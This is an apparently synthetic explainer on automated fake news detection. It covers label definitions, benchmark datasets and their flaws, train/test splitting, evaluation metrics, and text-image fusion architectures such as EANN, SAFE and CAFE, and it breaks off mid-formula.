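# Automated fake news detection with text, images and propagation graphs: methods and reported accuracy

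## What does a fake news detector take in and predict?

A fake news detector is a program that takes in a news story or social media post and returns a label, usually "fake" or "real", often with a probability. Fact-checking organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes make similar judgements by hand, which takes time and trained staff. Interest in automating the work grew after the 2016 US presidential election. In the last months of that campaign, the twenty most discussed false election stories drew about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, compared with 7.4 million for the twenty most discussed stories from major news sites, according to a count cited in *A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2020).

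Fake news detectors use up to three types of input: the text of a news item, its images, and the record of how it spread from user to user. Researchers call each type a modality, and a detector that uses more than one is multimodal.

### Fake news, rumours and what the label refers to

*Fake News Detection on Social Media* (Shu, Sliva and colleagues, 2017) defines fake news as a news article that is "intentionally and verifiably false". This excludes honest mistakes, satire that nobody would take for fact, and conspiracy theories too vague to check. Datasets rarely record what an author intended, so Zhou and Zafarani also give a broader definition, in which fake news is false news and "news" includes posts, claims and speeches as well as articles. The broader definition fits the data better, because in practice "fake" means that a fact-checker or other labelling authority judged the claim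 false, whatever the motive.

Researchers define "rumour" in different ways. In *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017) follow dictionaries in defining it as a circulating claim that is unverified at the time of posting and may turn out true, turn out false or stay unresolved. Another survey, *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2018), uses the word for verified false information. Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2023) observe in *Fake News Detection through Graph-based Neural Networks* that many studies use "rumour" and "fake news" interchangeably.

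Datasets also differ in what their labels mean. *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2017) presents Twitter15 and Twitter16, two collections of tweets with four classes: non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour and unverified rumour. In a widely used dataset from the Chinese platform Weibo, the rumours are posts that the platform's own debunking service had refuted. PHEME, a set of tweets about nine breaking news events, is often used with only two labels, rumour and non-rumour. A detector that scores well on that version can identify unconfirmed stories, some of which were true.

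Researchers must decide what each label applies to, as well as which classes to use. A tweet denying a false rumour concerns the same event as the tweets spreading it, but Ma and colleagues labelled such denials true.

Whether a claim is true is also a separate question from who published it, how it is written and whether anyone altered the picture. Checking truth directly means comparing the claim with outside sources, but many detectors and datasets use a proxy instead. For *FakeNewsNet*, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) collected false celebrity stories using ratings from a fact-checking site, GossipCop, but they labelled every article from E! Online as real because they regarded that entertainment site as trustworthy. Only the "fake" labels are therefore based on verdicts about individual stories. Style-based detectors measure features such as inflammatory wording and clickbait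 headlines, which can appear in accurate articles and be absent from invented ones.

*Verifying Multimedia Use at MediaEval 2016* (Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2016) describes a public competition in which a post counted as fake if its photo or video did not represent the event it referred to. Detecting whether someone had digitally altered the image was a separate task. One example is a Hurricane Sandy photo with sharks spliced into it, which is both altered and misleading. Another is a photo of two small children that people shared as a scene from the 2015 Nepal earthquake. The photo was genuine but came from Vietnam and, according to *Verifying Information with Multimedia Content on Twitter* (2017), was about a decade old, so even a perfect test for tampering would not have flagged it. *M4FC* (2025), a dataset of 4,982 images and 6,980 claims, divides the problem further into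 six tasks, including detecting fakes, verifying a photo's location and predicting the final verdict.

### One post as data

In an invented example, account A, which has 340 followers, posts "Harrow Lane bridge has just collapsed, cars in the water" at nine in the morning, with a photo of a broken bridge. Five accounts, B to F, repost it within the hour. The bridge is in fact standing, and the photo shows a collapse in another country years before, but the detector receives only the post and its reposts.

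Software cuts the text into words and word fragments and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. An encoder, a network that turns text or an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, then processes these vocabulary numbers. *r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019), which presents a dataset of over a million Reddit submissions, uses the pretrained language network BERT to turn each submission's title into 768 numbers. No single number has a readable meaning, but pretraining on large amounts of text tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings, and a classifier can use that similarity.

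The photo is already numbers, with three colour values for each pixel. The detector in *IDO* (2026) shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, and cuts it into 49 square patches, each 32 pixels wide. The patches go into an image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and the encoder produces a second embedding.

The spread needs more preparation. The source post together with all the reposts or replies that descend from it is a cascade, and for each item in it the record holds a user, a post and a time. To turn the cascade into a propagation graph, with posts or users as nodes and reposts, replies or follow relations as edges, researchers must work out who got the story from whom, which repost records often leave open. Dou, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, estimated it with two rules. If the user follows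 any earlier posters, the edge comes from the most recent of them. If the user follows none, it comes from the earlier poster with the most followers. For the bridge post this gives:

| Account | Minutes after A | Followers | Earlier posters it follows | Edge drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 340 | | (source) |
| B | 4 | 12,000 | A | A |
| C | 9 | 85 | A | A |
| D | 11 | 410 | A, B | B |
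| E | 30 | 60 | none | B |
| F | 52 | 1,900 | D | D |

The edge from B to E is a guess. Each node also needs features, which are the numbers attached to it. Dou and colleagues tried two options: ten facts from the user's profile, or an average embedding of the user's 200 most recent tweets. With profile facts, the bridge cascade becomes a grid of six rows and ten columns plus a list of five edges. Real graphs are larger. Those used by Dou and colleagues averaged 131 nodes for political stories and 58 for celebrity stories.

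A graph neural network, which updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, condenses the graph into another embedding. Dou and colleagues joined this embedding to that of the news text and fed the result to a small network that outputs two probabilities, one for fake and one for real. Other models also use the image. Combining embeddings of different modalities is called fusion. If the bridge post gets a probability of 0.83 for fake and the cut-off is 0.5, the detector labels it fake.

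### Training and splitting

Where does the 0.83 come from? Most detectors learn by supervised training, that is, from examples that already have labels. For each training post the network computes a probability of fake, p, and a loss function measures how far off it is. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the label is fake and 0 if it is real. For a post labelled fake, the loss is 0.19 if p = 0.83 and 2.30 if p = 0.10. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. *IDO*'s model went through its training data twenty times. Training doesn't check whether a post is true, so any pattern in the inputs that goes with the label will lower the loss, whether or not it has to do with truth.

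A network can also memorise its examples, so researchers hold some back from training. They fit the weights on the training set, choose between versions and settings on the validation (or development) set, and measure the final result on the test set. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) used 70% of its data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Dou and colleagues used 20%, 10% and 70%, which left about 63 political stories for training. The test set is useful only if nobody tunes the model on it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake news corpus, used the test set once per experimental condition.

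How researchers assign posts to these sets matters at least as much as the proportions. Suppose eighty other accounts had posted about Harrow Lane in nearly the same words, and all their posts were labelled fake. A random 70/10/20 split would put about 56 of those posts in the training set and 16 in the test set, and a network that had only learned to associate the street name with the label would classify the 16 correctly. Mu and colleagues found a real example in Twitter15, where a random split put two tweets about the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker in different sets, although they differ by a single word.

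An event-separated split puts all posts about an event in either the training data or the test data, so the two have no events in common, a condition that *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) states formally. Leave-one-event-out testing repeats this split with a different test event each time. With PHEME's nine events, researchers train the model on eight and test it on the ninth, repeating the procedure until they have tested on every event. If a dataset does not name its events, researchers can first group posts by similarity of meaning, as in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2026), and then assign whole groups to training or testing.

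In a chronological split, the model is trained on earlier posts and tested on later ones. This comes closest to real use, where a detector must judge posts newer than its training data. Mu and colleagues had to adapt the method for Twitter16 and Weibo, where the rumours and non-rumours date from different periods, so they split each class chronologically and then merged the parts. Neither of these stricter splits guarantees the other, because a split by event may train on a 2015 event and test on one from 2014, and a split by date can divide a long story between the training and test sets.

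### Reading the scores

Suppose a test set has 100 posts, 40 with the label fake and 60 with the label real, and a detector sorts them like this:

| | Predicted fake | Predicted real |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fake | 28 | 12 |
| Labelled real | 8 | 52 |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here (28 fake + 52 real) / 100, or 80%. It needs to be compared with the majority baseline, which is the 60% that a program would score by always answering "real". Precision is the share of flagged posts that were fake, 28 out of 36, or 78%. It would fall if fake posts were rarer than the 40 in 100 here. Recall is the share of fake posts that the detector caught, 28 out of 40, or 70%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 74%.

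That is the F1 for the fake class. The F1 for the real class is 84%, and macro F1, the average of the two, is 79%. A paper could therefore accurately report the same predictions as 74%, 79%, 80% or 84%, depending on the measure.

All these figures also depend on the cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 would flag fewer posts, which usually raises precision and never raises recall. Boididou and colleagues allowed competitors a third answer, "unknown", and warned of a similar trade-off. A system that uses "unknown" well gains precision but loses recall on every fake post it labels that way.

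ROC AUC does not require choosing a cut-off. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of real posts wrongly flagged (8 of 60 in the table) at every possible cut-off, and AUC is the area under it. Equivalently, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. The table's 40 fake and 60 real posts form 2,400 such pairs. If the fake post has the higher score in 2,088 of them, the AUC is 0.87. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* reports an AUC of 0.4974 for a control run in which the labels were shuffled so that there was nothing to learn.

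### Why text, image and spread can each mislead

Text is the obvious input to start with because it contains the claim, and false stories written for money or political gain may share a recognisable tone. But the text alone is often not enough to judge whether a claim is true. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, had eight experts examine 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. Every expert found at least half the claims impossible to assess without looking up evidence. Some claims are too vague to check even then. For example, nobody can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. The bridge post is specific enough to check, but a witness to a real collapse might write the same words.

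A photo can reveal that a post is fake if someone has altered it or if it doesn't match the text. In *The Paradigm Shift*, Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat authenticity of the media, consistency between media and text, and manipulative intent as separate dimensions, and argue that none is sufficient alone. The bridge photo passes on the first two because it is genuine and shows a collapsed bridge, as the caption says. An earlier publication of the same photo would expose the post, but that evidence lies outside the post itself. A false item can also contain genuine text or a genuine image, and if the fabricated part is missing, only genuine material remains. *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (2026) therefore uses separate labels for text and image.

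Detectors use a post's spread because other people's behaviour may hold information that the post lacks, such as when users question, deny or correct it. Ma and colleagues also expected rumours to start with obscure accounts and spread widely once popular ones join in, and ordinary news to start with popular accounts. The bridge cascade fits the rumour pattern, since A has 340 followers and B has 12,000, but a true report from an unknown bystander would fit it too.

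Users' reactions are also an inconsistent guide to whether a rumour is false. Zubiaga and colleagues report that after the 2010 earthquake in Chile, about as many tweets supported false rumours as debunked them. For three false rumours after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, supporting tweets outnumbered debunking ones by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1. In a study of nine breaking news events, users tended to support unverified rumours early on and to debunk the false ones only later. A detector that waits for that correction gives its answer after many people have read the post. At nine o'clock, before anyone has reposted the bridge story, its propagation graph is a single node.

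## Where do the examples and labels come from?

Researchers who study fake news detection often use the same few public datasets. The people who built these datasets used very different methods to find posts, decide which were false, and save whatever images and reactions they could get.

The table below uses the dataset builders' own counts where possible. The figures for Weibo-16 and the MediaEval images come from Cheung and Lam (2022), *Unifying Multimodal Source and Propagation Graph for Rumour Detection on Social Media*. Those for Weibo-17 come from *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, published in September 2026. A year in brackets is the year of publication, not the date of the posts. PolitiFact and GossipCop are the two parts of FakeNewsNet.

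| Dataset | Size and classes | Language | Years | Source of labels | Images | Spread data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 1,490 tweets: 374 non-rumour, 370 false, 372 true, 374 unverified | English | (2017) | Debunking sites' verdict on the event | None | Retweets and replies |
| Twitter16 | 818 tweets: 205 non-rumour, 205 false, 205 true, 203 unverified | English | (2017) | Debunking sites' verdict on the event | None | Retweets and replies |
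| PHEME, five events | 5,802 tweets: 1,972 rumour, 3,830 non-rumour | English | 2014–15 | Journalists | None | Replies |
| MediaEval Twitter set | About 15,600 tweets, roughly 60% fake | Mainly English | From 2012 | Organisers' check of each photo or video | 410 | None |
| Weibo-16 | 4,664 posts: 2,313 rumour, 2,351 non-rumour | Chinese | (2016) | Weibo's debunking service | None | Reposts and replies |
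| Weibo-17 | 9,528 posts: 4,749 fake, 4,779 real | Chinese | 2012–16 | Weibo's debunking service | One per post | None |
| Weibo21 | 9,128 posts: 4,488 fake, 4,640 real | Chinese | 2014–21 | Weibo's debunking service | One per post | No cascades |
| PolitiFact | 1,056 articles: 432 fake, 624 real | English | (2018) | Fact-checkers | 783 articles | Tweets, retweets, replies, follower links |
| GossipCop | 22,140 articles: 5,323 fake, 16,817 real | English | (2018) | Fact-checkers for fake, publisher for real | 18,417 articles | Tweets, retweets, replies, follower links |
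| Fakeddit | 1,063,106 Reddit posts, about 54% fake | English | 2008–19 | Forum | 682,996 posts | Comments |

### A verdict on each story

The most direct way to label a story is to look up what a fact-checker concluded about it. For political news, Shu and colleagues collected PolitiFact's verdicts and the web addresses of the articles it had checked. If a page had disappeared, they looked for an archived copy or used a program to search Google for the closest match.

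GossipCop rated celebrity stories from 0 to 10, and Shu and colleagues counted anything below 5 as fake. It was harder to use because it gave no URL for the original article and its headlines stated the correction instead of the rumour, as in "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report". To find the article, the program removed the negative words from the headline and searched for the rest. This search can return a different article on the same subject, perhaps one that denies the story, so a correct verdict gets attached to the wrong text.

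Journalists labelled PHEME by reading the tweets, according to *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter, 2016). When they spotted a breaking story that seemed likely to produce rumours, the researchers began collecting tweets about it. After the event, the journalists read the heavily retweeted ones in time order and marked each as rumour or non-rumour. This let them find rumours that a keyword search for known rumours would miss. To save time, they gave a repeated story the same label as before, so even PHEME contains some copied labels.

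Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) released a larger PHEME with true, false and unverified labels in *All-in-one*, and tested how well another reader could reproduce the journalists' judgements. One of them, who was not a journalist, labelled the rumours from the five largest events and agreed with the journalists on only 60–65% of the stories. The journalists had followed the events as they happened, and much of what they knew is not in the tweets. Thibault and colleagues warn that more than a quarter of the claims in each of PHEME and Twitter15 may be impossible to assess, even with a web search.

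### One verdict for a whole event

Ma and colleagues labelled Twitter15 and Twitter16 by event because reading every tweet is slow. They started from two older collections of events labelled as rumour or non-rumour, and replaced those labels with four classes based on articles at debunking sites such as Snopes. They then gave each source tweet its event's label, reversing it if the tweet denied a true or false rumour.

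This can go wrong when a tweet shares an event's keywords but makes a different claim. Wu and Hooi found a case involving MH17, the Malaysia Airlines flight shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Snopes had rated a claim about the crash false because the image was fabricated. A keyword search then picked up another tweet that mentioned the airline and a photo. That tweet linked to an authentic Reuters photograph but is labeled false in Twitter15. The rule for denials could not have caught the mistake, because the tweet didn't deny anything.

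Ma and colleagues also chose only popular tweets, reasoning that unpopular falsehoods do little damage. The smallest cascade in Twitter15 has 55 posts, and the average one has 223 spread over 1,337 hours (nearly eight weeks). A detector tested on complete cascades like these has far more data than it would have an hour after an ordinary post.

In the MediaEval set, each tweet takes its label from the photo or video it shares. The set has 410 images and some 15,600 tweets, or about 38 tweets per image on average, so one wrong decision about an image would mislabel dozens of tweets. The set also has much less visual variety than its number of tweets suggests.

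### Labels from the publisher or the forum

Labeling articles by their source takes less work than checking each one. Shu and colleagues did this for GossipCop, taking its real articles from E! Online. If that site published a mistaken story about a celebrity, it is labeled as real in the dataset.

Nakamura and colleagues went further and labelled all of Fakeddit this way. They took posts from 22 subreddits, the themed forums that make up Reddit, and gave every post in a forum the same label. Posts in "usnews" and in "mildlyinteresting", where people share everyday photographs, count as true. Headlines from the satirical site The Onion count as fake. In "photoshopbattles", users reply to a genuine picture with edited versions, and these replies count as fake.

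Their quality checks were light for a dataset of a million posts. They dropped posts with a score below 1, since a low score on Reddit often means that a post doesn't suit its forum. They also read ten random posts from each candidate forum and discarded the forum if any were off-theme. They kept 22 forums, having read 220 posts from them. Two of the researchers later sorted 150 image–text pairs by hand into the dataset's six finer categories, which include satire, misleading content and manipulated content. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

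In Fakeddit, a false news report posted in "usnews" is wrongly labelled true by default. The contents of the fake class may be a bigger problem. Satire, bot-written text and joke photo edits all differ from a false story that people believe, and a detector can do well on the dataset by learning what each forum's posts look like. Nakamura and colleagues removed some giveaways, such as the words "PsBattle" and "colorized", but could not remove a forum's whole style.

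### The platform's own debunking service

Researchers have mostly collected false posts in Chinese from Weibo, which runs a service that reviews suspicious posts and publishes refutations. Ma, Gao and colleagues introduced Weibo-16 in *Detecting Rumors from Microblogs with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Weibo-17 added pictures, and *MDFEND* (2022) presents Weibo21, whose posts cover nine subjects, including health, finance, disasters and the military.

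A service of this kind can refute only the posts it notices. If researchers treat unrefuted posts as true, they mislabel any false ones the service missed. The refuted and ordinary posts may also come from different periods, as they do in the Weibo data that Mu and colleagues split by date, because researchers take the refuted posts from an archive and have to find the ordinary ones elsewhere.

Of these datasets, PHEME's labels received the most expert attention, but the widely used version covers only five events and records whether a story was unconfirmed rather than whether it was false. Fakeddit is nearly 200 times as large, but people have checked very few of its posts individually.

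### Few datasets hold text, images and spread

Most of these datasets were designed for one kind of detector. Twitter15, Twitter16, PHEME and Weibo-16 originally had text and replies or reposts but no images, while the MediaEval set and Weibo-17 had images but no replies. Of the datasets in the table, only FakeNewsNet and Fakeddit included text, images and propagation data from the start, and Fakeddit's propagation data consists of comments, about 18 per post.

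In the GossipCop part of FakeNewsNet, Shu and colleagues found images for 16,767 of the 16,817 real articles but only 1,650 of the 5,323 fake ones. A program that labeled every article with an image "real" and every other article "fake" would be right 92% of the time. Dropping the articles without images doesn't fix this, because 91% of the remaining articles are real and a program could score 91% by always answering "real".

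Other researchers have tried to fill the gaps afterwards. Cheung and Lam went back to Twitter and Weibo for the missing material, with mixed results:

- **PHEME:** images for 2,438 of the 5,802 tweets.
- **Weibo-16:** images for 3,843 of the 4,664 posts.
- **Weibo-17:** 264,928 replies, or about 28 per post.
- **MediaEval:** 3,626 replies, or fewer than one for every four tweets.

A propagation graph built from the recovered MediaEval replies would therefore usually be a single node, so a model that combines text, images and propagation may have very little propagation data to use on that dataset.

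Some newer collections have text, images and propagation graphs, but they are small. *VGA* (Bai, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses two of them. WeiboCED, whose images other researchers added later, has 1,467 claims and an average of 397 posts per claim. DRWeiboMM, which Bai and colleagues built from ten years of Weibo rumours, has 3,202 claims and an average of 53 posts per claim. *FineFake* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a broader English-language collection of 16,909 items from eight platforms. It includes text and images, but social context for only some items.

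### Deleted posts and closed platforms

Datasets of social media posts also shrink over time. Many Twitter datasets are shared as lists of tweet IDs, so anyone who wants the text has to download it. Deleted tweets and tweets from suspended accounts are no longer available.

The losses can change a dataset's class balance as well as its size. *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020) lists 1,374 cascades for Twitter15 and 735 for Twitter16, down from the original 1,490 and 818. Deletion is the likely reason, though researchers also filter their data. Twitter16 had lost 16% of its false rumours but only 3% of its non-rumours, and Twitter15 had lost 9% and 3%. Two papers that report results on Twitter16 may therefore have tested on different tweets, and the later one may be missing the posts that drew the most complaints.

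Collecting the data again has become much harder since then. Ma and colleagues already could not get retweets or replies through Twitter's official API, so they took the names of retweeting users from an outside website and copied replies from Twitter's web pages. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended the free access that academic projects had depended on. The same year Reddit cut off Pushshift, the archive Nakamura and colleagues had used to collect Fakeddit, and later reopened it only to forum moderators.

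By 2025, Thibault and colleagues were excluding datasets that contained only tweet IDs from their keyword tests because they could not access the claims. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has offered a partial remedy by letting approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right to request data does not restore deleted tweets, however, and the established datasets remain in use. *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* still lists PHEME, whose tweets date from 2014 and 2015, among its points of comparison in 2026. Its new dataset, Weibo26, pairs text with images and has no cascades.

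### One name for several datasets

Papers often give a dataset's name without saying which version they used. The differences can be large:

| Name in a paper | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| Twitter | Twitter15 or Twitter16; the MediaEval set; a set of 554 claims with images used by Bai and colleagues |
| Weibo | Weibo-16; Weibo-17; Weibo21; WeiboCED |
| PHEME | 330 threads; 5,802 tweets from five events; 6,425 threads from nine events; a balanced sample of 973 tweets used by Wu and Hooi |
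| GossipCop | All 22,140 articles; the 18,417 with images; 5,464 propagation graphs |
| PolitiFact | All 1,056 articles; 314 propagation graphs |
| Fakeddit | All 1,063,106 posts; the roughly 680,000 with both text and an image |

"Twitter" is the most confusing of these names. In research on images it usually means the MediaEval set, and in research on propagation it usually means Twitter15 or Twitter16. The Twitter set in *VGA* comes from the data of Ma and colleagues, but Bai and colleagues downloaded it again and kept only claims with both text and an image. It has no tweets labelled "unverified", so classifying it is easier than classifying the four-class original.

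PHEME's versions differ in content too. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) introduced the smallest version in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*. According to Pheme (2016), the project that released it, 33 of its 330 threads are in German. The nine-event version adds four stories that the researchers already knew were rumours when they began collecting data. One was that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto, and 222 of the 229 rumour threads about it are labelled false. Adding such stories makes the mix of labels depend heavily on the event.

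What counts as good accuracy on GossipCop depends on the version of the dataset. Always answering "real" gives 76% on the full set and 91% on the articles with images. The graph version, which Karn and Jensen (2025) examine in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, has equal numbers of fake and real stories, so the same strategy gives 50%. An accuracy of 90% is therefore well above this baseline on the graphs but slightly below it on the articles with images.

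Fakeddit's variants are closer in size. Nakamura and colleagues count 682,996 posts with both text and an image, while *Multimodal Detection of Information Disorder from Social Media* (2021) reports 560,622 for training, 58,972 for validation and 58,954 for testing, a total of 678,548.

Published counts also contain mistakes, some of which are visible from arithmetic alone. Fakeddit's fake and true posts add up to 92,444 more than its stated total, exactly the size of a portion its creators did not release. Shu and colleagues give 5,323 fake GossipCop stories in their table and 6,048 in their text. Karn and Jensen list 41,740 nodes and 40,740 edges for PolitiFact's 314 graphs. Each graph is a tree, which has one more node than edges, so there should be 41,054 nodes.

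Cheung and Lam's description of their data contains several mistakes. In their text, the class counts for Weibo-17 are the ones listed in their table for the MediaEval set. The table also lists 105,354 replies for the five-event PHEME, but Kochkina and colleagues report that number as the total of all tweets, including source posts, in the nine-event version. The most consequential mistake is in the table's counts for the MediaEval set, which are 6,226 rumours and 9,405 non-rumours. The competition's organisers reported about 9,400 fake posts and 6,200 real ones, so the two classes seem to be swapped, and anyone using the table would compare a detector with the wrong majority class. Cheung and Lam's count of 2,438 images for PHEME, however, is more plausible than the 5,802 in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, which would mean that every tweet had an image.

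## How does a classifier judge text and image together?

Detectors that combine text and images differ mainly in how they fuse the two embeddings and in what their loss functions include besides classification error. The steps before and after fusion are mostly the same across detectors.

### From a post to a probability

For the invented post about Harrow Lane bridge, the text encoder produces an embedding for each word fragment and usually one for the whole caption. The image encoder does the same for the patches of the photo and for the whole photo. Detectors from around 2018 often used Text-CNN for the text and VGG-19 for the image. Text-CNN is a small network that slides filters along the words and keeps each filter's strongest response. VGG-19 is a 19-layer network trained to classify photographs by subject. Newer detectors use larger pretrained encoders, such as BERT for text and CLIP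 for both text and images.

The encoders' outputs differ in length, so each goes through a projection layer:

t = g(A·x + a)

v = g(B·z + c)

Here x comes from the text encoder and z from the image encoder. Training sets the weights A, a, B and c, and g is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *EANN* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2018) projects both embeddings to 32 numbers, while the 2026 detector in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* uses 512. Although t and v have the same length, the fifth number in each may represent unrelated things unless training has aligned them, as CLIP's training on pictures and captions does.

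Fusion turns t and v into a single list h, and the classification layer computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results. If w·h + b comes to 1.59 for the bridge post, p is 0.83. During training, the correction from the cross-entropy loss runs back through the classification, fusion and projection layers. It may also adjust the encoders, but many designs freeze some or all of them. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IMEX-FND*, freeze every encoder and train only the 33.5 million weights that come after.

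### Concatenation and cross-attention

The simplest fusion is concatenation, which places one embedding after the other:

h = [t; v]

Concatenating a text embedding t and an image embedding v, each with 32 numbers, gives a vector h of 64 numbers. If a single classification layer follows, its score is w₁·t + w₂·v + b, the sum of a text term, an image term and a constant. A photo of a collapsed bridge then raises or lowers the score by the same amount regardless of the caption, so the classifier cannot respond to a mismatch between them. Adding a hidden layer removes this restriction, but the network must then learn which combinations matter from labelled posts alone.

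Cross-attention lets one modality determine how much weight each part of the other receives. When the text queries the image, the network computes a score for every patch j, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum:

sⱼ = (Q·t) · (K·zⱼ) / √d

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

o = Σⱼ αⱼ (U·zⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the embedding of patch j, d is the embedding length, and Q, K and U are learned matrices. Suppose d is 4, the matrices leave everything unchanged, and the caption about the bridge has the embedding (2, 1, 0, 1). With three patches, one attention step looks like this:

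| Patch | Embedding | Dot product with text | Divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken span | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Water | (1, 0, 1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Sky | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 |

The output o is (1.58, 0.76, 0.42, 1.24), which summarizes the photo and gives the broken span the most weight. The detector in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* also runs this step in the other direction, with the image as the query over the words. It then combines the two outputs, partly by multiplying them number by number, and adds the original embeddings before classifying.

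Attention doesn't detect a mismatch by itself. The weights always add up to 1, so if the picture showed a cat, the model would still distribute all of the attention from the caption about the bridge over parts of the cat. Later layers have to detect from the output that nothing matched.

### Designs from 2018 to 2022

Wang and colleagues designed EANN, short for event adversarial neural network, to stop a detector from relying on clues specific to its training events, such as the street name in the bridge example. It has a second classifier that takes the same concatenated embedding and predicts which training event the post belongs to. The combined loss is

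L = L(fake) − λ L(event)

Both terms are cross-entropies, and Wang and colleagues set λ to 1. Training adjusts the event classifier's weights to lower L(event), while adjusting the weights of the layers that produce the embedding to lower L(fake) and raise L(event). This discourages embeddings that reveal the event, because they make L(event) small.

A gradient reversal layer makes this possible in a single training run. It sits between the embedding and the event classifier, passes numbers forward unchanged, and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. With λ = 1, if a weight's gradient is 0.5 from the fake news loss and 0.3 from the event loss, the update uses 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 instead of 0.8.

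Wang and colleagues tested EANN on event-separated splits and reported accuracy of 71.5% on the MediaEval Twitter set and 82.7% on Weibo-17. Without the event classifier, accuracy fell to 64.8% and 79.5%. The paper reports a 10.3% improvement on Twitter over att-RNN, an attention-based model from 2017, but that figure is the relative gain over EANN without the event classifier. The relative gain over att-RNN, which scored 66.4%, is 7.7%. The ablation still supports using an event classifier, but more than 70% of the tweets concerned a single event, so the Twitter result depends heavily on a few stories. A high event loss can also mean that the event classifier is too weak to detect event information that remains in the embedding.

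Khattar and colleagues published MVAE in 2019. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, draws a sample from it and rebuilds the input from the sample. According to *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021), MVAE encodes text with a network that processes the words in both directions and images with VGG-19. The decoder rebuilds both from one shared list, and a classifier predicts the label from the same list. *Exploring the Role of Visual Content in Fake News Detection* (2020) also describes this structure. The loss is the sum of the errors in rebuilding the text and the image, a term that keeps the distribution close to a standard bell curve, and the classifier's cross-entropy.

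Because the decoder has to reconstruct both the text and the image, the shared list must keep information about the image even if the text alone would predict most labels. But good reconstruction also requires keeping many other details, including the event-specific words that EANN is designed to remove. *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) reports that MVAE clearly outperformed att-RNN and EANN. In a 2026 rerun on PHEME, MVAE performed worse than newer designs.

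Zhou, Wu and Zafarani (2020), in *SAFE*, measure the match between text and image directly. They first run the photo through a captioning program, which describes it in a sentence, and then encode this sentence with the same kind of network as the article. The similarity score is

s = (t·v + |t||v|) / (2|t||v|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, rescaled to run from 0 (opposite) to 1 (same direction). A second loss assumes that mismatched articles are more likely to be fake:

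L(similarity) = −[y log(1 − s) + (1 − y) log s]

This loss is small when a fake article (y = 1) has a low s or a true one has a high s. SAFE adds a weighted version of it to the ordinary classification loss. Zhou and colleagues expect mismatches because publishers may choose an eye-catching but irrelevant picture, or may be unable to find a genuine picture of something that never happened. One false story about a death, for example, carried a photo of someone smiling.

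They used chronological splits of PolitiFact and GossipCop, with the newest 20% of articles for testing. The accuracies were:

| Version of SAFE | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4% | 83.8% |
| Text and image, no similarity | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| Similarity only | 73.8% | 81.2% |
| No image | 72.1% | 80.2% |
| No text | 67.4% | 72.1% |

Similarity added nearly 8 points on PolitiFact but only 2.4 on GossipCop, where a classifier based on word counts reached 83.6%. The far larger gap in F1 on GossipCop, 0.895 for SAFE against 0.466 for word counts, is misleading because the two scores must be for different classes. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent only if SAFE's F1 is for a class that makes up about 74% of the test set, which must be the true articles, and the word-count F1 is for one that makes up about 23%, which must be the fake ones.

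In CAFE (2022), Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that a single fusion rule suits every post. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Interactive Mixture-of-Experts for Fake News Detection*, describe how CAFE fits one variational autoencoder to the text and another to the image, then measures how far apart the two resulting distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, this gives an ambiguity a, and the fused list is

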